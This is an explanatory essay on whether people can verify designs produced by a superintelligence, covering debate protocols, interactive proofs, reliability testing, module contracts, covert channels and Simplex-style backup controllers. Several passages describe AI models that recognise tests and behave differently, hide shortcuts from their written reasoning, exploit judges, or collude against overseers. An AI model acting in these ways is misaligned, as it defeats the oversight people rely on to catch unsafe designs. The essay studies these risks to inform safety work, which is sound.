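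He had lowered his confidence slightly a few weeks earlier, when AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which says that each extra switch must multiply the time needed for the hardest switch puzzles by at least some fixed factor. The result makes little practical difference so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method just tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 switches and rules, far more than any computer could store. The refutation is also an example of checking without understanding. Lean has checked the proof in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), but the paper is labelled "Human understanding: some parts".

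The definition of NP covers only "yes" answers. When no setting obeys all the rules, nobody knows of a kind of short evidence that would always prove it. Safety claims usually take this form, for example that no combination of inputs will make a lift move with its door open. A single bad input proves that a design is unsafe, and anyone can check it, but there may be no such simple proof that a design is safe.

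### Sending a design back

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks people draw too broad a conclusion from NP, the class of problems whose answers are easy to check. NP shows at most that checking an answer is easier than producing one when checking is easy. Wentworth's counterexample is a program that halts, or eventually finishes. Anyone can write one, but no general method can tell whether any given program will halt.

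Alan Turing showed that no checker can always tell whether a program will halt or run for ever. If a checker could, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would run for ever if the checker predicted that it would halt, and halt if the checker predicted that it would run for ever, so the checker would be wrong either way.

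Rice's theorem extends this to every property of what programs do, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. The software newsletter Computer Things points out that a perfect bug finder is therefore impossible. For example, any program that leaves a user's files alone can be given a last line that deletes them. The new program is harmless only if the original never finishes, so a perfect detector of harmful programs would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

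But Rice's theorem only rules out methods that must work for every program, so people can still choose programs that are easy to check. For example, a program that never goes back to an earlier instruction must finish, and people can check its code to see that it never does. The operating system Linux takes this approach. Users can load small programs into its core, but a verifier first tries to establish that each one finishes and uses only the memory it is allowed to use. If the verifier can't establish this, Linux rejects the program, even if it is harmless, and the programmer has to rewrite it more simply.

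Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, gave Wentworth a similar reply. If he asked for a program that halts and could not tell whether the one he received did, he would send it back. He compared this with asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.000001 inches would be very hard to measure, but he could ask for a taller one. Under this policy, people would reject some excellent designs, as they would if they chose a heavy bridge that engineers understand over a light one that nobody does. The policy works well only if the designs that pass are good enough.

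A designer can also make checking easier by supplying evidence with the design. Multiplying the primes 83 and 97 gives 8,051. To check that 8,051 is the product of two primes, someone who isn't given them has to search for them. If the number has 617 digits, no published method can find the primes in a reasonable time, but a computer that is given them can check the answer in a fraction of a second. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a related result about software. Finding true statements about what a program does is harder than checking statements that somebody supplies, although Rice's theorem limits both.

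Wentworth worries mainly about a designer who wants to deceive. Such a designer could search for a harmful design that passes the check, and each rejected attempt would show it a little more about what the checkers notice. Christiano answered that people could have other AI systems look for flaws and then judge their reports. Finding a security flaw in a program can be extremely hard, but confirming one that someone else has found is usually easy. He had looked at entries to a contest for malicious code that appears innocent, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out.

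Wentworth thought this was weak evidence, because flaws that people could not recognise even when somebody pointed them out would rarely get into the record. Christiano suggested looking for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take an expert ten or 100 hours to confirm. Christiano has the stronger argument for software, where anyone who claims to have found a security flaw can prove it by using it to break in. A flaw in a crop or a drug is harder to demonstrate if the harm would appear only after years of use.

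A mistake can be hard to find but easy to recognise once someone points it out. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Other mathematicians could then see that he was right. But people who had relied on a superintelligence's design for 11 years might no longer be able to withdraw it. Even fixing a hundred flaws wouldn't show that none remain.

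### Plans that branch

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that checking will fail when it matters most, on plans powerful enough to end the period in which AI could destroy humanity. Such a plan might include DNA sequences that supposedly code for a tiny factory, which would build a more general one. Biologists might work out that the sequences could do this, but they would struggle to confirm that the sequences would do nothing else.

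Soares also thinks a real plan would be more like a tree than a story. The plan might be to build a laboratory, run some experiments, think about the results, and use them to build the factory. The later steps depend on results that nobody has yet. If there are 20 experiments with three possible results each, the plan has about 3.5 billion branches, and a reviewer who reads a plausible account of one of them knows little about the rest. Approving the plan therefore amounts to trusting whatever will make the later decisions.

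People could avoid approving the whole tree in advance by making the AI stop after every experiment and propose the next step. They would then review 20 decisions instead of 3.5 billion branches. This would be slow, though, and a harmless-looking step might prepare for a harmful one. They could also impose a rule on every branch, such as a ban on anything leaving a sealed laboratory. Like the switch on the lift door, such a rule works without anyone predicting what will happen. But it prevents only the harms it covers, and the plan would be useless if the results could never leave the laboratory.

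Christiano rejects Soares's conclusion because it doesn't match his experience of research. He thinks checking is much easier than producing in almost every field. Physicists who could never have invented quantum mechanics can see how well it explains their measurements. Someone who cannot design a graphics chip can run programs on one. People can judge software by using it, reading a clear explanation and running good tests. He also dislikes the idea that safety depends on a single decisive act. If it doesn't, people might be able to check many smaller contributions one at a time.

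In most of these examples, the makers are honest and some mistakes are tolerable. Journal reviewers are useful even if they miss many errors, but missing one error in a design for a new organism might be catastrophic. People who lack expertise also may not know what to look for. A customer can see that a program runs without realising that no other programmer will ever be able to change it.

Christiano accepts that people are easier to fool when they look at something only briefly. He expects that if they look for long enough, with help from critics who know as much as the designer, the easiest way to pass will be to do good work. If he is right, and critics can steer people to the branches that matter, Soares's tree is less of a problem than it seems. How well that would work is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one.

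### How a weak checker can question a strong prover

A superintelligence could hand over a design and also answer questions about it. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an interactive proof as an exchange between a powerful prover and a much weaker checker who does not trust it. The prover can convince the checker of a true claim, but the checker will very probably reject a false one, whatever the prover does.

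Suppose *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1, and the prover claims that the four possible values of 5 + 2*x* + 3*y* + 4*xy* add up to 34. (The values are 5, 7, 8 and 14, so the claim is true.) The checker can test the claim without adding them up:

1. The prover adds the values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 while leaving *x* open, and sends the result, 13 + 8*x*. The checker tries *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, gets 13 and 21, and confirms that they add up to 34.
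2. The checker picks a random whole number from 0 to 999 for *x*, say 7. The prover's formula gives 69, so the prover must now show that the two values for *x* = 7 add up to 69.
3. The prover sends a formula for *x* = 7 with *y* left open, 19 + 31*y*. The checker tries *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, gets 19 and 50, and confirms that they add up to 69.
4. The checker picks a random number for *y*, say 4. The prover's formula gives 143. The checker then works out the original expression once, for *x* = 7 and *y* = 4, and also gets 143.

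If the prover falsely claims that the total is 36, it has to send a formula whose two values add up to 36, such as 13 + 10*x*. The true formula is 13 + 8*x*, and two different straight lines cross at most once, so at most one of the 1,000 numbers that the checker might pick would hide the lie. With *x* = 7, the false formula gives 83 instead of 69, so the prover has to lie again in the next round and take the same risk. If neither of the checker's picks hides the lie, the checker's own calculation in step 4 exposes it. The prover's chance of getting away with the lie is at most about two in 1,000.

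The method saves no work on four numbers, but it saves a lot on longer sums. With 20 variables instead of two, the sum has 1,048,576 terms. As long as the formula never multiplies a variable by itself, the checker needs only 20 rounds and one calculation, and if the checker picks from a million numbers each time, the prover's chance of cheating successfully is at most 20 in a million. The checker then knows that the total is right without learning why.

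The computer scientist Adi Shamir later proved that exchanges like this can settle any question that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. For many games of limited length, one such question is whether a player can force a win, which depends on the whole tree of possible moves. So having billions of branches does not by itself make a plan impossible to check.

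But the checker needs an exact formula for what counts as success, and must be able to put numbers such as 7 into it. Chen and colleagues explain that these proofs do not work for calculations that depend on something the checker cannot look inside, such as a person's judgement. For example, a lawyer can say whether a contract clause is fair, but the checker has no formula for the lawyer's judgement that it could put numbers into.

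### Debate between AI systems

Adding a second prover avoids this problem. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Suppose one AI has drafted a long contract and claims that it meets the client's instructions. Whether it does depends on a million small judgements about what the words mean. In a simple form of debate, that AI writes out all the judgements and its opponent disputes one, so the judge has to decide only that one.

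In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras prove that debate can work when both AI systems have realistic limits on their computing power. The amount of human judgement needed stays constant, however long the calculation is. This partly provides the critics Christiano has in mind, because the opponent finds the disputed step and the judge needs to understand only that step.

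According to Chen and colleagues, the guarantee assumes that the two AI systems have equal abilities, that they have good reasons to oppose each other, and that one of them is truthful. The third assumption depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, which may not be true of every subject. Two copies of a superintelligence would have equal abilities, but they might do better by misleading the judge together. The guarantee also requires that the judge be right about the disputed step and that somebody be able to break the problem into steps that people can judge.

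Even an honest opponent may be unable to find the false step in a long argument. If one of 1,000 plausible steps is subtly wrong, the opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false but need an impossibly long time to find the error. Researchers call this the obfuscated argument problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules so that the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of having to find the error. If 1,000 independent steps each have a 99.9% probability of being true, the chance that they are all true is only about 37%. The prover can then dispute an estimate, and the debate moves on to that step. This version assumes that the conclusion does not depend on tiny differences between the estimates.

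Researchers are still refining the rules of debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the example of an AI agent that carries out an entire social science research project, where no automatic score measures everything that makes the work good.

Chen and colleagues show that people can sometimes check a conclusion with only one prover. Suppose a conclusion depends on a million human judgements but would stay the same if up to 1% of them were wrong. A dishonest prover would have to falsify more than 10,000 judgements to change the conclusion, and a person who checked 500 at random would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one of them. Spot checks would not work for a contract that a single bad clause can ruin, and a single flaw can also ruin many safety-critical designs. Other researchers have proved that no method with one prover works for every calculation that relies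 on human judgements.

Experiments with people give debate modest support. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The topics were ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Combining several judges through weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

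The judges started below 50% because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a mistaken belief about the subject. The debates clearly helped, but individual judges still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time, which is far too often for approving a drug or a power grid. Debate also didn't reliably help weaker AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could have been due to chance.

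The way a judge uses the argument seems to matter. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI solved a programming or logic problem, a second criticised the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. Criticism improved the judge's decisions in three of the five combinations of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two combinations, judges tended to treat the criticism as testimony and summarise it instead of checking it. A single round of criticism worked about as well as a longer debate.

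None of these experiments involved anything like a superintelligence. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work by Engels and others, who measured how often weaker systems succeed in overseeing stronger ones in four games, including debate. Oversight succeeded most often in debate, but it succeeded less often in every game as the stronger system improved.

### A billion hours of testing

Engineers often check a design by using it and seeing whether it fails. This needs no explanation or proof, but it works badly for very rare failures. Designers of the most critical aircraft systems aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In the early 1990s, NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli showed that testing could not establish that software meets such a target.

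If a system fails once in a billion hours on average, its chance of running for *t* hours without failing is:

*e*^(−*t* / 1,000,000,000)

To be 95% confident that a system fails no more than once per billion hours on average, testers would have to run it without a failure for about three billion hours, or 342,000 years. A system with exactly that failure rate would have only a 5% chance of running that long without failing. Ten thousand copies running side by side would need 34 years, and if any of them failed or the designers changed anything, the testers would have to start again.

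A simulation that ran a thousand times faster than real time could cut the 34 years to under two weeks. But the result would then depend on the simulation's accuracy, and simulations leave things out, as the physicists who designed gravitational-wave detectors found with heat in the mirror coatings.

Engineers sometimes try to improve reliability by running two separately written programs, so that one can take over if the other fails. If each fails in one hour out of 100,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody could establish this independence without as much testing as it would take to measure the combined failure rate directly. Different programmers often make mistakes in the same difficult places, and two copies of a superintelligence would probably have even more mistakes in common.

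The calculation also assumes that hours of testing are like hours of use. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. On the road, some produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More hours of the official test would not have revealed this, which researchers discovered by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment in the back.

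A design that misbehaved only when it was no longer being tested could pass all three billion hours. Soares expects an AI that can invent powerful technologies to know when it is being tested and when its actions have real consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already recognise many of the tests Anthropic gave it. Testers can try to make their tests look like ordinary use, but the designer might be much better than they are at telling the two apart.

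This is less of a problem for designs that cannot detect a test. A steel beam behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. An engineer who measures how a metal pattern on a wireless chip responds to signals can be fairly confident that it will respond the same way next year. The danger is greatest for designs that contain computers, take in a lot of information about their surroundings, and come from a designer with something to hide.

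### Explanations from the designer

People could also ask the designer to explain. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI studied how to train language models to give explanations that people can check. They found that training a model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging these solutions.

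The researchers then trained a small AI to judge solutions, a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that the judge would accept, and a "sneaky" model to write wrong ones that it would also accept. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful model's solutions, which suggests that what is clear to a small AI is often clear to a person. But they became worse at judging the sneaky model's solutions. Skill at writing clear explanations can also make false ones convincing. Elasky and colleagues point out that this kind of training aims at readable reasoning rather than true conclusions.

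Later approaches put more weight on whether the conclusion is true. Chen and colleagues describe "self-proving" models, which learn to support each answer with an interactive proof. The checker's questions protect against false answers even if the model is dishonest, but only for problems that have such proofs. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training in which one AI proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and an AI judge decides. This reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored during training. Carro and colleagues report that debaters in another experiment also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

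A language model often writes out its reasoning before it answers. Training can make this reasoning a less reliable account of what the model does, even if it seems more candid than an explanation prepared for people. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a case where a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have thought that the model had largely given up shortcuts. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

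Sincere-sounding explanations from a superintelligence would also be hard to resist. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Asking for donations is very different from explaining a circuit, so the study doesn't show how easily AI could mislead an engineer. But it is a good reason to give no weight to feeling convinced. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is much like a judge who hears only one advocate. In earlier experiments with a single advocate, judges made many of their mistakes because the advocate had obscured the relevant evidence.

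An explanation from an untrustworthy designer can still be useful if it points to something people can check. If a superintelligence says that a lift's door switch cuts off all power to the motor, an inspector can trace the wires, and the result does not depend on the designer's honesty. But if it says, "This plan is safe because I will make good decisions when the time comes," the inspector has nothing in the design to check.

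## If every module is safe, is the whole safe?

An inspector who traces the wires from a lift's door switch only has to check one module. If people could check every module of a superintelligence's design, they might be able to use the design without understanding all of it. But they would also have to show that the modules stay safe when working together.

Engineers use contracts to specify what each module must guarantee about its outputs, given assumptions about its inputs. For example, a valve's contract might be that it keeps the pressure in a tank below 8 bar as long as the pressure in the supply pipe stays below 20 bar. As *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) explains, people can then break a requirement on a whole system into requirements on its modules and analyse each module separately. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee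 reasoning.

The question is simplest to answer when the modules form a chain. *Pacti* (2023), which presents a tool for combining contracts, gives an example with two modules, neither of which puts out a larger number than it takes in. The first module's contract covers inputs up to 2, and the second's covers inputs up to 1. The chain is guaranteed to work only for inputs up to 1, because an input of 1.5 might pass through the first module unchanged and be too large for the second.

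### Two modules in a loop

Suppose module A keeps its output at or below 10 if its input is at or below 5, and module B keeps its output at or below 5 if its input is at or below 10. If an engineer connects each module's output to the other's input, both modules can still exceed their limits. Arguing that A stays within its limit because B does, and that B does because A does, is circular.

For example, A might double its input and B might halve it, which satisfies both contracts. If B's first output is 4, A outputs 8, B outputs 4 again, and the loop stays within both limits. But if B's first output is 6, A outputs 12, B outputs 6 again, and both modules exceed their limits forever. Neither breaks its contract, because neither ever receives an input that its contract covers.

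The loop is safe if B's first output is at most 5. The proof goes through time one step at a time:

1. A receives at most 5, so it puts out at most 10.
2. B receives at most 10, so its next output is at most 5.
3. A again receives at most 5, so the same argument applies to the next round, and to every round after that.

*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses the same kind of argument, called induction, to prove that a single module keeps its contract.

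The wording of the contracts matters too. Suppose A's contract requires only that its output always be at most 10 if its input is always at most 5, and B's requires only that its output always be at most 5 if its input is always at most 10. A could put out 20 in the third round, and B could then put out 8. A would not have violated its contract, because its input went above 5. Each contract should instead require the module to stay within its output limit as long as its input has been in range so far. Neither module can then be the first to exceed its limit, so both stay within their limits.

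Promises that something will eventually happen need even more care. If two people at a door each promise to go through after the other, they can both keep their promises by standing there forever. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) describes rules that computer scientists developed to prevent such circular promises.

Useful assumptions can also be hard to find. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that if two communicating programs are safe together, there is always a true assumption about the second program under which the first is safe. But the assumption used in the proof is a complete description of the second program. If no simpler assumption is enough, the contract saves no work.

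### Leaks that no module causes

Even if every module has a certain property, the combined system may lack it. Secrecy is an example, if it means that secret information makes no difference to anything outsiders see. A lecture in UC Davis' *Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) illustrates this with three programs. Louie and Dewey take no input and can write to a public screen. Hughie reads a secret bit, 0 or 1, and has no output. None of them can leak the secret on its own.

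An engineer then lets Louie and Dewey send messages to Hughie. Each has a mailbox that holds one message, and a program that tries to send to a full mailbox has to wait.

1. Louie and Dewey each send one message, try to send a second, and have to wait.
2. Hughie reads the secret bit. If it is 0, Hughie takes the message from Louie's mailbox. If it is 1, Hughie takes the message from Dewey's.
3. The program whose mailbox is now empty sends its second message and moves on to its next instruction. Louie's is to write 0 on the screen, and Dewey's is to write 1.

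The screen now shows the secret bit. Messages travel only towards Hughie, but removing a message from a mailbox affects the sender. The engineer had not counted that effect as an output.

A more complete list of outputs would expose this leak. The computer scientist Daryl McCullough found a subtler one, which McLean (1994) analysed in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*. McCullough's example works roughly like two offices that process secret files. Occasionally an outsider tells both to cancel their work. An office with a file on its desk stays silent, while one with an empty desk tosses a coin and, on heads, announces that it had nothing to cancel. Each office finishes its files so quickly that its desk is always empty when the order comes. Outsiders therefore hear its announcement half the time, whether or not it has handled any files, and learn nothing about them.

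Now suppose each office sends its finished files to the other. A file goes back and forth forever, so one of the desks always has a file on it, and the two offices can never both make the announcement.

| Who makes the announcement | No secret file | A secret file |
|---|---|---|
| Neither office | 25% | 50% |
| Only the first | 25% | 25% |
| Only the second | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 25% | 0% |

An outsider who hears both announcements knows that there is no secret file. An insider who could add or withhold files could use this to send messages out, at roughly a sixth of a bit per cancellation. McLean found that the loop caused the leak. Modules that work side by side, or pass information in only one direction, keep this kind of secrecy.

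Contracts like those for A and B do not cover secrecy. An inspector can see that an output has exceeded 10 by watching the system run once, but to find out whether a secret affects the output, the inspector has to consider what else could have happened. A program can therefore lose its secrecy when its possible outputs are restricted. For example, a program that may display any digits reveals nothing about a secret number. If it is changed so that it always displays the secret number, it still does only what the original might have done, but it now reveals the number.

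Some stricter kinds of secrecy do survive when modules are combined. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one, restrictiveness, which a system has whenever all its modules have it. But strict rules can exclude harmless designs. The UC Davis lecture describes another rule that survives combination but forbids a program that only copies public information into a secret file.

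### Ariane 5

Engineers can also break an assumption because nobody wrote it down. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains that the rocket's guidance unit was practically the same as one that had worked well on Ariane 4. The unit's software had to convert a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which holds numbers up to 32,767. Ariane 5 had a much higher horizontal speed early in its flight than Ariane 4, so the number was too large. The unit reported an error and shut down, as its specification required. The main computer then treated the error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

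The engineers had looked for errors of this kind. They found seven numbers that might be too large for their conversions, protected four, and left the other three because they believed these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. They were wrong about the one related to horizontal speed. Their reasons did not appear in the code, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification. The calculation that caused the failure served no purpose after lift-off.

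The tests had the same gap. Engineers tested the guidance unit rigorously on its own, but never with Ariane 5's flight path. They also simulated whole flights, but with software in place of the real guidance units. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board thought it risky to assume that testing the unit alone, or using it on Ariane 4, had shown that it would work on Ariane 5. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised that teams would in future exchange both kinds of information a contract needs. Those responsible for the whole rocket would learn how each piece of equipment behaves, and those responsible for the equipment would learn how the rocket would use it.

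### Does safety belong to the system?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks accidents like this show that engineers are wrong to look for safety in individual components. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes her view that safety is "a system property, not a component property". She told the trade magazine Control that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed". Ariane 5's guidance unit, for example, shut down as specified. Leveson wants engineers to treat safety as a control problem, limiting how a system's parts interact and using feedback to enforce those limits. Leveson (2019) adds that some properties also depend on the people and organisations around the machine.

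Engineers who use contracts can accept much of this. They too begin with a requirement on the whole system and work out what each module must do to meet it. Their method would probably have saved Ariane 5, because a written limit on horizontal speed would have shown that the old unit did not suit the new rocket.

But contracts protect people only from the dangers and effects that somebody has listed. Modules can also affect each other outside their interfaces. Lecture notes from the University of Oregon describe the computer scientist Butler Lampson's 1973 idea of a covert channel, such as a program's effect on how busy a computer is. A program barred from sending messages could keep the processor busy for a second to signal 1 and leave it idle for a second to signal 0. Another program on the same computer could read the signal by timing its own work. So Leveson's objection still applies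 to any design whose modules have effects that the contracts leave out.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Ariane 5 had a backup guidance unit, but it ran the same software as the main one and failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. Three separately written programs could take a majority vote instead, but the usual calculation of how much this helps assumes that the programs fail independently, which Butler and Finelli questioned.

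Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases.

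Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. In two cases, eight programs failed together. Students at different universities also made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two.

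Voting would still have made failures about 19 times rarer. The average program failed on 702 of the million cases. The published counts imply that at least two programs in a group of three would have failed together on about 37 cases, averaged over every possible group. If the programs had failed independently, that number would have been about one. Knight and Leveson concluded that separate versions may be much less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. They also warned that other programs might give different results.

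Comparing separate versions of a program can also reveal mistakes. Railway engineers in Gothenburg, Sweden, used two programs to control signals and had the lights turn red whenever the programs disagreed. This works for trains because they can stop safely, but it gives no protection if both programs make the same mistake.

### AI systems that make the same mistakes

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program, and that people have begun to experiment with the approach again. People might likewise ask several AI systems to check a superintelligence's design. Extra checkers would help less if they often made the same mistakes.

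*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. Among human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If *n* forecasters make equally large errors that average out to zero, and *r* is the correlation between any two of them, then averaging their forecasts leaves this share of one forecaster's mean squared error:

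(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*

Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would cut the error to 47%, while three models with a correlation of 0.77 would cut it only to 85%. Even a million such models could not bring it below 77%.

Models newer than GPT-4o will not necessarily be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if each is accurate overall or if they come from the same developer. The questions may explain some of this, for example if one wrong answer is closer to the truth and better models choose it more often. But the checker will miss a mistake it shares with the designer, whatever the cause.

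Agreement between two copies of a superintelligence would therefore be weak evidence that a design is safe. A proof and a physical test are less likely to share an error, because a false assumption in the proof won't necessarily affect the test. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for faults that could affect several backup units at once and change the units to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the units different.

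### Safe agents in combination

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by using tools, and many can now pass parts of a task to other agents. Suppose one agent can read medical records but cannot send messages, and another can send messages but cannot read records. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can if the first can pass information to the second. Spera (2026) proves more generally, in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, that two agents may together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone, if it requires something from each.

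Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that the counterexample is deliberately simple. He examined 900 records in which AI systems used several tools, and 42.6% included a step that needed two or more other things at once. So the conditions for the problem are common, though this doesn't show how often they lead to harm.

A computer can check for this problem if people have written down the rules by which capabilities combine. It starts with a list of everything the agents can do, then keeps adding whatever the rules make possible until there is nothing left to add. If leaking the records is not on the final list, no combination of those rules allows it. But the computer will miss any leak that depends on a rule nobody wrote down.

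In experiments, agents have also made each other less reliable. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) studied agents that delegate work, using planted forged records supporting a wrong answer. Agents that would have answered correctly alone accepted the wrong answer in 553 of 900 trials (61%) when they delegated to weaker agents, but in only 11 of 540 (2%) when they delegated to equally capable ones. A company that tested only its strongest agent would have greatly underestimated the risk.

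*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) attributes these failures to how the agents are connected. It reports that a group's answer can change dramatically when the agents act in a different order, and that an early mistake can spread through the whole group. It also argues that larger or better-aligned models won't solve these problems. That seems too strong as a general claim, given how much difference the stronger agents made in the experiment with forged records.

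*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) proposes estimating the risk of a whole combination of agents, using the fact that the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances. If ten agents each have a 0.1% chance of breaking a safety rule, the chance that any of them does is at most 1%, even if their errors are related. The sum therefore doesn't depend on the errors being independent, an assumption that Knight and Leveson's experiment contradicted. But testers have to measure each agent's risk under the conditions the other agents will create. The sum also leaves out cases like the medical records, where every agent may follow its own rules.

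### A designer that looks for gaps

Ariane 5 failed by accident, but a superintelligence with aims of its own might deliberately choose modules that pass every separate check but do harm together. A design with 1,000 modules has about half a million pairs, and a computer might be able to test them all. But it has more than 41 billion groups of four, and if the harm required four particular modules, testing every pair would not reveal it.

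The designer could also exploit effects that no interface lists. A blind search has already done this, when one of Bird and Layzell's evolved circuits picked up radio signals from a nearby computer. A superintelligence could do the same on purpose, and might know about effects that people have never noticed. Confirming that every module meets its contract would not show that the contracts list every way the modules affect each other.

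People can make hidden effects less likely by keeping modules physically apart, with separate power supplies and metal shielding. They can also choose simpler connections. If a full mailbox discarded new messages instead of making the sender wait, Hughie could not use it to control what Louie and Dewey write, though some messages would get lost. Sending information in only one direction would prevent leaks like the one between the two offices, but many machines need a loop. A thermostat, for example, has to measure the temperature of the room it heats.

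## Can a small part that people understand keep the rest safe?

People could leave most of a design opaque and let one small module that they fully understand overrule the rest. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this with a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and brakes. The instructor can prevent a crash without knowing why the pupil is about to cause one.

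### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". He explains it with programs that sort lists. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program always sorts correctly, but cannot prove anything about a faster one. They can still use the fast program safely:

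1. A small verified module lets the fast program rearrange the items on the list, but not add, delete or change any.
2. When the fast program finishes, the module goes through the list once to confirm that the items are in order.
3. If they are not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead.

The final list is always correct, even if the fast program is badly wrong, but people may have to wait for it. Checking a list of a million items takes about a million comparisons, while sorting it with a simple method such as bubble sort may take 500 billion.

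Machines that move are harder to protect, because often nobody can say whether a particular steering command is correct. In Sha's solution, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, verified controller stands by as a backup. A switching rule allows any command, correct or not, unless it might take the machine into a state from which the backup could not recover.

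Roughly speaking, the Boeing 777's normal flight software is new and complicated, but the aircraft also has a second controller that uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which engineers had used for over 25 years. Sha says the new software should keep the aircraft within the conditions the old laws can handle.

Sha prefers one simple backup to several complex versions that vote. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarises the model behind this preference, in which cutting a program's budget to a third cubes its chance of working. If one program with the full budget works 90% of the time, each of three programs with a third of the budget works 73% of the time, and a majority of them is right only 82% of the time. If the single program works 99% of the time, the vote does better, at 99.7%. But this assumes that the three programs fail independently, and Knight and Leveson's 27 student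 programs did not.

### When to brake

Suppose an opaque controller is driving a car towards a wall at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), and the backup can slow the car by 8 metres a second every second. Once the backup brakes, the car needs this distance to stop:

speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres

If the monitor checks ten times a second, the backup has to take over about 28 metres from the wall rather than 25. Between checks, the car could travel two metres and speed up to 20.3 metres a second, and it would then need almost 26 metres to stop.

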